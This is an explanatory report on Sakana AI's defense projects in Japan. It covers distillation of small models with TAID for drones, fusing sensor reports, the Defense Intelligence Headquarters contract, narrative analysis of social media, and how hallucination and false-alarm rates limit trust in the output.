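| 1.5 billion (TinySwallow-1.5B) | 3 GB | 0.75 GB |
| 2 billion (TAID-VLM-2B) | 4 GB | 1 GB |
| 32 billion (the model TinySwallow learned from) | 64 GB | 16 GB |

A model's size also limits its speed. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and the processor normally has to read all the model's parameters for each piece. If a device can read 50 gigabytes per second, a 1-gigabyte model can write at most 50 pieces per second, so a 30-piece report takes at least 0.6 seconds. A 16-gigabyte model would need almost 10 seconds, even if the drone could carry the memory.

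Sakana AI used this kind of rounding in *TinySwallow-1.5B-Instruct-q4f32_1-MLC*, a version it released for people to run on their own devices. The format name indicates 4-bit parameters. Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, and a model also needs memory for the text and images it is processing. A separate technique cut this working memory to a fifth, according to a summary of Sakana AI's fiscal 2024 project for NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research.

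### How TAID trains a small model

A small model trained in the ordinary way is usually much worse than a large one. Distillation narrows the difference between the small model, called the student, and the large one, called the teacher. Shing, Misaki and colleagues (2025) presented Sakana AI's version, Temporally Adaptive Interpolated Distillation (TAID), at the machine learning conference ICLR.

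A language model gives every candidate for the next word a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for all the candidates, which contain more information than the correct word alone. If the teacher gives a blurred vehicle an 89% probability of being a truck and splits the rest between tractor and car, the student learns both the most likely answer and how uncertain it is.

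The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With *p* for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, it is the sum over all candidates of

*p* × log(*p* / *q*)

averaged over the positions in the text. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make this number smaller.

A student with 1.5 billion parameters can't reproduce everything a teacher with 32 billion does. Earlier researchers had found that a larger teacher can even produce a worse student, which they called the curse of the capacity gap. The ordinary KL measure heavily penalizes the student for ruling out any word the teacher gives some probability, so the student may spread its own probability too thinly over many words. Reversing the measure, by swapping *p* and *q*, makes the student concentrate on the teacher's most probable words and neglect the rare ones. This would matter in a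 military report, because a student that gives the word "bridgelayer" almost no probability will write "truck" when shown one.

TAID gives the student an easier target first. It blends the student's own scores with the teacher's:

*pₜ* = softmax((1 − *t*) × student's scores + *t* × teacher's scores)

The loss is the KL divergence from this blend to the student, the sum of *pₜ* × log(*pₜ* / *q*). The blend equals the student when *t* is 0 and the teacher when *t* is 1. The training program treats the student's scores inside the blend as fixed, so it can reduce the loss only by moving the student toward the blend.

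Suppose the next word must be "truck", "tractor" or "car". The student puts the three in the ratio 1:4:1 and so favors "tractor". The teacher puts them at 16:1:1. Blending scores amounts to multiplying powers of the probabilities, so at *t* = 0.5 each entry is the square root of the student's number times the teacher's. That gives 4:2:1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. For this student, before it has learned anything, the targets are:

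| *t* | Truck | Tractor | Car | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 67% | 17% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 34% | 49% | 17% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 29% | 14% | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 77% | 14% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 89% | 6% | 6% | 1.29 |

Ordinary distillation starts at the last row, where the loss is 1.29. At *t* = 0.5 the loss is about a third of that, even though the target already gives the right answer the highest probability. Half of the blend comes from the student, so once the student has learned the ratio 4:2:1, the target becomes 77% truck with *t* still at 0.5. The target therefore moves toward the teacher both because *t* rises and because the student improves.

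The simplest schedule raises *t* in a straight line over the course of training. Shing and colleagues add an adaptive rule, which first measures how much the loss has fallen since the last step, as a share of its previous value, and smooths that figure into a running average *m*. It then raises *t* by

*α* × sigmoid(*m*) × (1 − *t*)

where *α* sets the pace and the sigmoid function squeezes *m* into the range from 0 to 1. If *α* is 0.1 and *m* is 0, the sigmoid is 0.5, so *t* moves from 0.40 to 0.43 in one step. At 0.90 the same rule adds only 0.005. The student gets through the easy early targets quickly and has more time for the hard ones near the end. The straight line remains as a minimum, so *t* can't stall.

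TAID worked best where ordinary distillation did badly. Shing and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to imitate Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and had GPT-4 grade its conversation. TAID scored 4.05, ordinary KL distillation 2.71 and the best rival method 3.48. The adaptive schedule accounted for much of that lead, since TAID with a straight-line schedule scored 3.44. With two other pairs of models, TAID beat the best rival by only 0.13 and 0.08. When used to continue a model's general training on about 20 billion pieces of text, it averaged 40.10, barely above the 39.91 for ordinary KL distillation.

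The experiment on teacher size is more relevant to a drone. The researchers trained a student model of only 70 million parameters with teachers of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The student improved steadily as the teacher grew under TAID, whereas larger teachers sometimes produced worse students under both versions of KL. TAID also gave rare words nearly as much probability as ordinary KL did, while reversed KL gave them only about a fifth as much.

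### The models TAID produced, and small models since

The page for Sakana AI's *TinySwallow-1.5B* lists Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the teacher and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the student, both from the Chinese company Alibaba. Using one model family is convenient because TAID adds up scores word by word, which requires the teacher and student to have the same vocabulary. Sakana AI then trained the student further on Japanese text. In early 2025, Sakana AI reported that TinySwallow performed best among Japanese models of similar size and could run as a chatbot offline on a phone or PC. The company called it an experimental prototype and advised against using it for critical tasks.

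TAID-VLM-2B, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters described in the TAID paper, is a closer precedent for the March commission than the text-only TinySwallow. It averaged 56.43 on a public set of image tests, ahead of InternVL2-2B at 53.96 and Phi-3-Vision, which is twice its size, at 53.60. Sakana AI built it more than a year before winning the commission. The company trained the paper's English text model, TAID-LLM-1.5B, using a teacher model with 72 billion parameters. That model scored 52.27, one point above the next-best model.

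These results are nearly two years old, and the beaten models date from 2024. Developers have since improved small models. A poster from the Japanese competition FT-LLM 2026 reports that a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters outscored an earlier Japanese model with 14 billion on questions about images. This is only one comparison, made by the model's own developers, and at 4 bits their model would take up 4 gigabytes, four times as much as TAID-VLM-2B. Still, the result suggests that Sakana AI would do better to apply TAID to a newer pair of models than to put its 2025 model on a drone.

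General image tests are also a weak guide to how well a model would do this job. A model that explains a street photograph well can still be bad at counting trucks under trees from 100 meters up. To train a model for this, Sakana AI would need aerial and infrared images of military vehicles, preferably with reports written by soldiers. The company has not announced any such data.

### From pictures, sound and positions to one map

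A vision-language model can read a picture because it converts the picture into the same kind of data as words, which a language model represents as long lists of numbers. An image encoder divides the picture into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each. A projector then converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words, so the model can process the picture and a question about it together.

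The projector has to learn this conversion. The FT-LLM team first trained it on about 1.1 million pairs of images and text, only some of them in Japanese, then trained it together with the language model on about 12 million more examples. The model can take in sound the same way, using an encoder that works on short slices of a recording instead of squares of a picture.

Sakana AI's more practical option is to have each device interpret its own data and send a report to headquarters, which combines it with the others. Headquarters loses detail this way, but its system keeps working when one sensor fails. Sakana AI could instead build one large model that takes in raw pictures and sound together. Such a model might detect that an engine gets louder just as a truck moves, but it would need all the raw data in one place, and the link is too weak to carry it.

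For a commander to use them, all reports need positions on the same map. Basic geometry can give a position from the drone's location, height and camera angle. If a drone is 100 meters up and its camera points 45 degrees downward, the camera is aimed at a spot 100 meters ahead. An error of 3 degrees in the angle shifts that spot by about 10 meters. If the camera points only 15 degrees downward, the spot is 373 meters ahead, and the same error shifts it by 65 to 97 meters. A useful report therefore includes the likely error along with the position.

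Suppose the drone places the trucks 400 meters from a bridge, with a typical error of 20 meters, and the microphones place the engines 460 meters from it, with a typical error of 40 meters. The system first has to determine whether these are the same vehicles. Errors of 20 and 40 meters combine to a typical difference of about 45 meters (the square root of 20² + 40²), so the 60-meter gap between the two positions is not unusual, and the system can treat the reports as a match.

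It then averages the positions and gives the more precise sensor more weight. The standard weights are 1/20² and 1/40², or four to one:

0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 460 = 412 meters

The combined position estimate has a typical error of about 18 meters, slightly better than the drone's alone. The microphones add little to the position but can help more with identification. Suppose trucks and tractors were equally likely before any report. If the drone's model labels trucks as "truck" four times as often as it does tractors, that label raises the odds of a truck to 4 to 1, or 80%. If a truck is also twice as likely as a tractor to produce the recorded sound, the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89%.

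This multiplication is valid only if the two sensors make their mistakes independently. A camera and a microphone come fairly close to that, but two drones with the same model and the same view will probably make the same mistakes. A report that reaches headquarters by two routes adds no evidence the second time. The system therefore has to record where each report came from, so that it doesn't raise its confidence by counting the same evidence twice.

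Errors in matching can be worse than errors in position. If the system fails to match two reports of the same three trucks, the map shows six. If it matches too readily, it merges two separate groups 60 meters apart. A truck driving at 30 kilometers per hour covers 2 kilometers in four minutes, so an old report of a moving vehicle may match no newer report, or the wrong one.

Established formulas do this arithmetic more reliably than a language model. A language model would be useful for reports that people write in their own words, where it could recognize that "three lorries by the ford" and "trucks halted at the crossing" may describe the same vehicles.

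Lattice, made by the American company Anduril, is the best publicly documented working system of this kind. According to the Defense Science and Technology Board, it analyzes data from several types of crewed and uncrewed equipment in real time and produces a shared picture of the battlefield. Image-recognition AI identifies targets, and predictive models estimate the enemy's intentions and rank the targets. The software then passes the resulting decisions to weapons. Anduril built the first models from the American military's research data and simulations, then refined them with data from Lattice's use. Sakana AI has no comparable store of field data and would probably need the GSDF to collect one.

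Reports that do not match can also be informative. At ATLA's November 2025 symposium, the engineering company IHI presented AI that combines data from satellites carrying different sensors. Australian Defence Magazine's *Japan's defence tech rise on show at ATLA symposium* describes how it could find "dark" ships, which give off radio signals but do not broadcast their identity. Finding such a ship requires comparing the two kinds of signal. A system for the GSDF could look for similar mismatches, such as engine noise from a wood where the cameras show only trees.

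### The drone demonstration of November 2025

Sakana AI's own presentation at that symposium dealt with a different part of the problem, flying the drone. Sato explained that developers had needed to train a specialized AI for each task and each type of aircraft, and to retrain it when conditions changed. Sakana AI proposed using a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that can already recognize a fire or a tank. The user writes a mission in ordinary language, and the model uses it, the camera image and other sensor data to choose a command such as moving forward, turning or climbing.

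In one of Sato's examples, the drone's mission is to photograph the surroundings of any wildfire it finds. The model generates a note that it has found a fire and should first approach and take pictures. It then issues two commands, `move_forward(30)` and `capture_image()`. Because the commands are generic, the same model could in principle fly any drone that can carry them out.

For the demonstration, the company gave the model a more military mission. It had to find a tank, observe it from as close as possible, turn to search for other tanks, and land when it finished searching. The video showed the room where the drone flew, the view from its camera and the model's decisions side by side. The "tank" was presumably a scale model, since the flight took place indoors.

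This showed that a general model could connect a written instruction to a camera image and a sequence of flight commands. That is an advance over programming each maneuver, because a soldier could change the mission by rewriting a sentence. The model also generated explanations of its decisions in words, and one such as "tank found, moving closer" is already a simple report. Sakana AI's March commission is for this reporting part of the work.

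The indoor flight left most of the military problem untested. The drone faced no wind, rain or darkness, and no enemy hiding or jamming its signals. Sato's slides don't give the number of attempts or the success rate, so viewers can't tell whether the video shows a typical flight or the best of many. A single search also doesn't show how the model would behave when there is no tank to find.

It is also unclear where the model ran. In a drafting note left on the slide, someone asked whether to emphasize that it works on the device, but the slides don't identify the model or give its size or hardware. If the drone sent its images to a large separate computer, the demonstration has little relevance to small models. Response time also depends on where the model runs. A model that needs one second per decision is fast enough for a drone hovering indoors, but a drone flying at 10 meters per second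 would travel 10 meters before the next command.

Three weeks later, the company showed a set of drone control systems at ATLA's industry exhibition. Bell's *New tech on show at ATLA's DIPEX* describes a "base model" that takes plain-language instructions for any type of drone. A "small base model" built on TinySwallow could run offline on a phone and operate small drones with limited functions. TinySwallow can't read images, so it would need other software to describe what the camera captures, or a person to give the instructions. The two exhibits therefore don't show that Sakana AI had a single model in 2025 that could both read images and fit on a small drone's computer, although TAID-VLM-2B suggests it could build one.

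ATLA has a growing interest in drones that can operate without a communications link. In August 2026 an ATLA tender sought research on AI for the drones that will accompany Japan's next fighter. These drones must interpret their surroundings and act sensibly after losing contact, and explain their decisions to the pilot. ATLA's Ground Systems Research Center is separately developing ways for one operator to control a group of uncrewed vehicles that monitor an area. Sato listed coordinated flight as a possible use of Sakana AI's technology, but the tank demonstration involved a single drone.

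According to the Defense Science and Technology Board, Anduril's general-purpose drones use established algorithms to control flight and avoid collisions, and a transformer to interpret images. This division would also suit the GSDF, because a language model that responds a second late could crash the drone if it had to spot a power line, but would only delay the report by a second if it were describing a truck.

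## How is AI to help the ministry's intelligence analysts?

Sakana AI's second defense contract is meant to help analysts at the Defense Intelligence Headquarters in Tokyo. They write reports for the officials and commanders who set policy and direct operations. The ministry wants to know what kinds of AI would help the analysts, so it is paying Sakana AI to build a test model and survey the available technology. The March commission, by contrast, is meant to speed up commanders' decisions.

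### What the tender asked for

The tender of March 6 to 23, 2026, covered "comprehensive analysis", which draws on every available source, including public material, radio signals, images and maps. In English, Sakana AI calls this "all-source analysis", the usual term among intelligence agencies.

Suppose a minister's office asks whether a neighboring navy is about to hold an exercise. A public notice closing an area of sea, a burst of radio traffic and a satellite picture of an empty pier each mean little alone. An analyst who remembers seeing the same three signs last year will connect them, but a colleague who joined in the spring may file them separately without comparing them.

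The tender notice describes much the same problem. Analysts rely on courses, private study and experience, so the quality of their results and their use of material already collected depend on each person's skill. The amount of material is also nearing the limit of what people can collect, analyze quickly and store for others to reuse. The ministry expects ordinary commercial AI to help somewhat, but does not consider it reliable enough for this work because its information may be wrong, old or incomplete and it can produce plausible falsehoods.

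The ministry expected to sign a contract by early June 2026. The contractor has to design a test model and give it to analysts by April 1, 2027, the start of fiscal 2027, then adjust it based on their comments. Throughout the contract, it surveys AI technology in Japan and abroad, including methods still in the laboratory. From the second half of fiscal 2026, it works on the technical, financial and legal obstacles to using that technology. A final report is due in March 2028, at the end of fiscal 2027. As with the March commission, a working system would need a separate order.

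The notice gives a reference amount of ¥320 million for all of this, less than a quarter of what DISTI is paying for its rocket motor. The ministry calls the figure a guide, but it required applicants to keep their estimates at or below that amount. The price in the signed contract is unconfirmed.

The trial uses only public information, free or paid. Throughout the contract, the contractor may handle some protected information, but only on paper. In the navy example, the test model could read the notice closing the sea area and perhaps examine a commercial satellite image, but it would never receive the radio intercepts. This is a sensible precaution with an unproven system from a new supplier, but it means the trial will test only open-source intelligence. The main reason to have all-source analysts is to combine open and secret sources, and the ministry will reach 2028 without direct evidence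 of how well the model does this.

The contractor must also meet the ministry's information security rules by March 31, 2027, and applicants could earn points by promising to comply sooner. Sakana AI set up its defense subsidiary four months before that deadline, citing stricter protection of secrets as one reason.

### How the scoring favored start-ups

The ministry gave up to 70 points for the proposal and up to 30 for being a start-up or small technology company of a recognized kind, and did not score price. The full 30 points went to companies that applied alone and had either been selected by the government for its J-Startup support programs or won one of two national start-up awards.

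| Applicant | Bonus | Technical points needed to beat a large firm's perfect 70 |
|---|---|---|
| J-Startup company or award winner, alone | 30 | 41 |
| Other qualifying small technology company, alone | 20 | 51 |
| Either of these, in a group with a large firm or other business | 15 | 56 |

A start-up with 41 technical points, or 59% of those available, would finish with 71 and beat a large firm with a perfect proposal. With 40 technical points it would tie, and the ministry would then compare scores on the most important items, where the large firm would have full marks. The rules also discouraged start-ups from partnering with large firms. A start-up with the full bonus lost 15 points by bringing in a large firm, so the partnership raised its total only if the partner added more than 15 technical points.

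Two of the technical criteria also suited Sakana AI. Applicants could earn points for a method other than using commercial AI unmodified. They could earn more points for an advantage over the scaled-up transformer models in commercial products, such as maintaining accuracy while spending less on computing. Sakana AI has specialized in such methods since its founding.

A bonus makes sense if the ministry wants suppliers it has never worked with, since a young company will usually lose to an established one on staffing and experience. But a 30-point bonus is so large that the result is weak evidence that Sakana AI submitted the best technical proposal. The scores, the number of applicants and the size of Sakana AI's bonus are unconfirmed. The company won a minister's prize in the Japan Startup Award 2026, but it announced the prize after the contract, so any bonus was probably based on some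 other status.

Because price was left out, applicants also had little reason to quote much less than ¥320 million, although one scored item compared the estimate with the expected benefit.

Sakana AI confirmed the award in a blog post in the summer of 2026, after its post about a contest that ended on July 26. Unless the company delayed the announcement, the work started a month or two later than the ministry had planned, leaving about eight months to get a model to the analysts.

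### The AI Scientist's loop, applied to intelligence

The best guide to what Sakana AI will build is the method it has already demonstrated on social media. Sato based it on the AI Scientist, and the two run through nearly the same steps:

| Step | AI Scientist | Intelligence analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Proposes an idea and checks that it is new | Decides what to analyze |
| Gather evidence | Runs an experiment | Searches social media |
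| Score | Rates its own results | Rates what it has found |
| Interpret | Works out what the results mean | Extracts the points that matter |
| Report | Writes a paper with charts | Writes a report with charts |
| Revise | Reviews the paper and tries again | Comments on the report and tries again |

Sato singled out two ideas in the design. The first is trial and error modeled on evolution, in which the system makes many attempts, grades them and slightly changes the better ones. The second is using a language model as a judge to score things that are hard to measure. One of his slides shows an AI-written paper with a score of 6 out of 10.

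The AI Scientist has a respectable record in its own field. Its second version explored several lines of work as branches of a tree, and one of the resulting papers passed peer review at a machine learning workshop. People can work with the third version to refine its hypotheses, and it is designed to verify every claim. Sakana AI's staff also checked the claims in a paper written with it, which the ALIFE 2026 conference then accepted for its main program.

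This record only partly carries over to intelligence, because the two loops gather evidence differently. When the AI Scientist proposes a better way to train a model, it can train the model and measure the result, so a bad idea fails. When an intelligence system flags a foreign ministry as the possible planner of a campaign, it can't rerun the campaign without the ministry. It can only look for more posts and have a language model rate how convincing they are, so a persuasive but false explanation may survive every round.

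When Sakana AI released new versions of Marlin, its commercial research agent, in November 2026, it wrote that judging quality is the hard part of research that has no single right answer, and that "thinking longer is not the same as thinking better." Marlin's most thorough mode draws on about seven times as many sources as the basic one and writes reports about five times as long. The additional sources could help an analyst, but the longer reports would add to what is already too much reading.

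### How the system finds narratives

A narrative is a storyline that many separate posts promote. Sato gave the example of posts about the rescue effort after a disaster. Some claim that the authorities are deliberately keeping supplies from certain areas, and some claim that rescuers have abandoned the victims. Others praise the rescuers' devotion or complain that a particular country's help is late. Few posts promoting the same narrative would use the same wording.

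A language model can recognize a storyline even when posts don't name its subject, because it processes the meaning of whole sentences. According to Sakana AI (2026), its system analyzed posts demanding that Japan's prime minister withdraw an "erroneous" statement and identified the narrative that Japan was interfering over Taiwan. A search for the word "Taiwan" would have missed those posts.

The system then groups similar narratives into broader ones and places them on a map, where distance represents difference in meaning. To build such a map, developers usually have a model turn each text into a list of numbers. Real systems use hundreds of numbers per text, but if each narrative had only two, "supplies are being withheld" might be at (1, 9), "rescuers abandoned us" at (2, 8) and "thank you, rescuers" at (9, 1). The first two are 1.4 units apart, while the third is about 10 or 11 from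 either, so the software groups the two complaints. On Sato's map, color shows the group a post belongs to and size shows how far it has spread. The system can also alert an analyst when one group suddenly grows.

Sakana AI calls its way of exploring the posts "novelty search", a term from evolutionary computing for rewarding results that differ from earlier ones, even if they score no better. Applied to posts, it would keep the system from reporting the same popular complaint repeatedly and push it toward storylines it hasn't listed yet. This is useful in intelligence because a new narrative with 50 posts may matter more than an old one with 50,000.

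The search uses three different language models. If each independently missed one narrative in five, all three would miss a given narrative less than 1% of the time. But models trained on similar text tend to miss similar things.

In the last step, the system generates many hypotheses about the narratives and attaches the data and reasoning behind each one. An analyst examines the evidence, asks for more analysis and discards the weak hypotheses.

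The system helps more with the amount of reading than with the ministry's other problem, which it says is that its analysts are unequally experienced. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 1.1 million posts would need more than 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, and automatic reading saves that labor. But checking 200 hypotheses at half an hour each would still take 100 hours, and checking them well requires experience. A new analyst using the system would have far more leads, but would not necessarily be better at judging them.

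### What did the Yomiuri study find?

On November 7, 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi answered a question in parliament about a "survival-threatening situation", the legal condition under which Japan may use force when a country with close ties to it is attacked. China objected to what the answer implied about Taiwan, and criticism of Japan spread on social media.

Junya Ishii, an analyst and project manager on Sakana AI's defense team, presented an early analysis of the dispute on December 17, according to the Nakasone Peace Institute's *AI×インテリジェンス 認知戦での活用* (2025). His team had collected many posts about Japan-China relations, grouped the narratives and traced how they spread. The team also compared the narratives with diplomatic events and examined how extreme the posts were and whether they might be propaganda. Ishii also showed the AI checking specific claims. It found errors in a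 statement by China's foreign ministry and judged as inaccurate foreign reports that Japan had declared it would defend Taiwan.

The larger study followed in March 2026, in partnership with the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a national newspaper. The system analyzed 1.1 million posts and produced several hypotheses. One was that, after Takaichi's answer, China considered a unified strategy before it began criticizing Japan on a large scale. The newspaper's reporters asked experts and government officials in both countries about this hypothesis and found support for it.

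This is the best public demonstration of the method so far, because people outside the company tested a conclusion with evidence the AI didn't have. It also shows a sensible division of labor, in which software suggests where to look and people check whether the suggestion is right.

The hypothesis could still be wrong, because the posts don't show what officials were doing during the pause before the wave of similar criticism. November 7 was a Friday, and the posts would look much the same if diplomats and state media had simply waited until after the weekend for an official line and repeated it as they would if Beijing had worked out a strategy. Only the officials' interviews with reporters could separate these explanations, but Japanese officials might want the criticism to look orchestrated, and Chinese officials might want their government to look deliberate and united. Sakana AI did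 not specify which officials confirmed what.

The choice of hypothesis also matters, because some hypotheses can fit the data by accident. If a system produces 100 and each has a 5% chance of an accidental fit, about five will fit. The newspaper checked one, and nobody has published a success rate for the rest, so the study shows that the system can produce a good lead but not how often it does. The study also did not measure what analysts would have found alone in the same time, and an experienced China correspondent might well have suspected a coordinated campaign without AI.

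The sample also limits which narratives the system can find. The AI could find posts about Taiwan that never mention Taiwan, but only among the 1.1 million posts that someone had already collected, probably by choosing search terms or accounts.

Sakana AI has since applied the same kind of analysis to the American midterm elections in an "Intelligence Report". Repeated public reports would be a good way to build a track record, provided they include predictions that readers can later check.

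### The two competitions

Sakana AI's award at the 2025 ATLA and DIU competition is weaker evidence. The 60 companies had a month to write their proposals, and officials from both countries chose six finalists in each of two categories, biological threats and disinformation. Sakana AI was the only company to reach both finals, which is impressive for a newcomer to defense, but it won neither.

Sakana AI's disinformation entry proposed a model that detects images and videos made by AI and explains its decision to the user. The entry had little to do with narratives. The company tested the model on real and generated pictures of wars and disasters, including output from Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E, and described the accuracy as high without giving a figure. For biological threats, it proposed forecasting outbreaks with simulated people who move around a city. The judges chose among proposals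 and pitches, so the award shows that they found the ideas promising.

The second contest, the DIVER OSINT CTF, tested performance. It is a "capture the flag" contest, in which teams earn points by solving puzzles that, in this case, require open-source research. In a typical puzzle of this kind, teams work out where a photograph was taken. The 2026 edition ran online for 24 hours from July 25, in English and Japanese, according to CTFtime, a website that lists such events. Sakana AI's defense and intelligence team finished fifth and credited part of its work to an agent based on Fugu.

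Fugu divides a task among other models, has their work checked and combines the answers, according to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*. For a photograph, it might have one model read the street signs, another search for the shop names and a third compare the result with satellite images.

Fifth place means little without the number of teams, which is unconfirmed, and the headline does not show how the work was divided between the agent and the people. The contest is still relevant to the Intelligence Headquarters because analysts spend a lot of time finding and confirming facts like these. But the organizers already know the answer to each puzzle and give no points for a wrong guess, whereas an analyst who misjudges what a foreign government intends learns of the mistake months later, if at all.

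### The communications ministry's system

Sakana AI has built its most complete system of this kind for a civilian customer, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省). The ministry selected the company for a fiscal 2025 program against false information online. The program included 14 technology developers, Sakana AI among them, and six research bodies, according to the ministry's brochure.

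Sakana AI's *画像・動画を中心としたSNS上の投稿の真偽判定システムの開発・実証* (2026), its report to the ministry, describes a system that maps the narratives on X and scores the posts in them for likely falsehood, so that staff can decide which to deal with first. The system then judges whether a post is true, using its text, images, sound and video. Finally, it proposes a response and simulates the effect of publishing a correction.

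Sato's slides include an example of the truth check. A post shows an alligator on a road and claims the animal was in Tokyo. The AI finds that the picture probably comes from Old 30 Road in Onslow County, North Carolina, and marks the post as unreliable because the two places don't match. It gives its reason in words, so a fact-checker can confirm the location in a minute or two.

On a test set that the company collected from real posts on X, the system averaged 84% accuracy. How useful this is depends on how common false posts are. If 50 posts in 1,000 are false and the system is right 84% of the time about both true and false ones, it flags 42 of the 50 false posts, but also 152 of the 950 true ones. Only about one flag in five is then correct, so staff would still need to check the flagged posts. The system could nevertheless reduce their work, because they would have 194 posts to check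 instead of 1,000, though they would miss eight false ones.

Journalists and fact-checkers helped Sakana AI set the requirements, and a study group at the Nakasone Peace Institute reviewed the system and found it useful. The group knows the subject well, but it had hosted Ishii's talk in December and had already been discussing Sakana AI's work with the company, so its review was not fully independent. The simulated corrections need more caution than the rest because they depend on how the developers expect people to react, and the report's short version does not compare them with a correction that someone actually published.

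The Intelligence Headquarters could use the map and the truth checks almost as they are, since its trial also relies on public information. But its analysts need a wider range of sources. The system's core works with X, and Sakana AI expects to have to adapt it to other platforms' rules and limits on data.

### How does this compare with DISTI's own project?

The narrative analysis system that Digital Recipe is developing for DISTI is closer to Sakana AI's work for the communications ministry than to the Intelligence Headquarters contract.

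| | Intelligence Headquarters contract | Digital Recipe's project | Communications ministry's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Defense Intelligence Headquarters | DISTI | Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications |
| Developer | Sakana AI | Digital Recipe | Sakana AI |
| Material | Public information of many kinds, during the trial | Information that foreign countries spread on social media and elsewhere | Posts on X |
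| Result | A tested model and advice on which AI to adopt | Estimates of truth and intent, and a draft reply | A map of narratives, truth ratings and proposed responses |
| Stage | Model due by April 2027 | Demonstrations under way in November 2025 | Completed in March 2026 |

Digital Recipe fine-tunes its commercial model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Specialists from several fields work with its engineers, and the team built early demonstrations to help users picture working with the system. Sakana AI's approach relies more on several models searching together. Fine-tuning should work well for narratives that resemble the training examples, but a search for novelty has the advantage when an opponent tries something new. The ministry would learn a good deal by testing both systems on the same posts.

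The two defense projects also serve different purposes. An intelligence report informs a decision-maker, who may take no action, whereas Digital Recipe's system drafts a message for Japan to publish in reply. ATLA's slides on Digital Recipe's project rule out spreading disinformation, manipulating public opinion or otherwise damaging trust in Japan.

ATLA defines "narrative" more narrowly than Sakana AI does, as a story that someone has deliberately created to make a policy goal seem legitimate. Sato's examples include gratitude toward rescuers, which can arise without anyone creating it. Software can measure how similar posts are and how fast they spread, but the wording alone rarely shows whether anyone planned the posts.

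Suppose that after an earthquake, 500 social media accounts post that rescuers have abandoned them. The accounts may belong to angry residents, or a foreign agency may be running them. To tell the difference, an analyst would want to know when the accounts were opened, whether they post at the same second, and whether the people behind them are near the earthquake. If the system wrongly labels residents' posts as foreign propaganda, the ministry could publish a rebuttal to people who are still waiting for help.

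## How far can the output be trusted?

Sakana AI's software could mislead its users in ways other than mistaking an earthquake survivor for a foreign agent. In its tender notice for the Intelligence Headquarters contract, the ministry warned of old or incomplete information, hallucination (plausible but false answers) and bias in a model's training data. Applicants could earn points for technology that limits hallucination.

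At the river crossing, a model might hallucinate a fourth truck. If its training pictures mostly showed trucks on open roads, it might miss one parked under trees. A correct report of three trucks might also be out of date an hour later.

The ministry's list of dangers leaves out deliberate deception, although the same notice mentions that other countries' defense authorities are working on ways to disrupt information in peace and war. The list also leaves out the risks that several models may agree because they share a mistake and that a busy officer may accept a confident answer without checking it.

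### How often do current models guess?

The most useful current figures on hallucination come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health, business and engineering. It has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model guesses when it should have declined to answer.

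The November figures below for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Google's models come from the test's own results page. "Effort" is how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | 55% |
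| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. If the first guesses on 59% of the remaining 30, it gives about 88 answers, of which 18, or one in five, are wrong. If the second guesses on 4% of them, it gives about 71 answers, of which one is wrong. An analyst would have to check the first model's answers one by one, but could reasonably spot-check the second's.

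A model can answer most questions correctly and still guess at many of the rest. Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic is the most accurate model on the test, with 79% of the questions answered correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, is 67, so it answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly. When it didn't have the correct answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time instead of declining to answer.

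A model can also store few facts and rarely guess. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%. A model that small can't store many of the answers, so it presumably declines most of the questions. This would suit Sakana AI's drone model, because "vehicle, type unclear" is a better report than the wrong type.

Models have improved quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 on the net scale when it launched the test in November 2025. The top score is now 67, on a version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop in the hallucination rate from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

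OpenAI published a far lower hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra. On launch day, its blog post first gave 4.2% and later 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate. The gap between 2% and 51% is too large to be due to chance, so the two organizations must have been measuring different things. If the ministry wrote "a hallucination rate below 5%" into a contract without defining the term, the requirement would mean very little.

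These tests measure what a model remembers, while an intelligence system mostly works from documents it has just retrieved. Its typical mistake would be a sentence that the documents don't support. Artificial Analysis checks for this in a separate test of legal work, where a panel of three judges compares each document the AI writes with its sources. The AI gets no credit for a document that contains a serious hallucination, even if everything else in it is right. The same rule would suit intelligence reports, since a minister who reads one can't tell which sentence is false.

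### Why most alerts can be false

As with false posts on X, most alerts can be wrong when real targets are rare, even if the detector is accurate. Suppose software examines 10,000 drone images, 20 of which show a missile launcher. If it detects 95% of the launchers, it finds 19. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,980 images, it raises about 200 false alarms. Only 19 of its roughly 219 alerts, or about 9%, are correct.

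A second sensor, such as a radar, can help a lot. The table assumes it has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as the first.

| When the system raises an alert | Launchers found | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first sensor detects something | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| Both sensors do, and their errors are independent | 18 | 4 | 82% |
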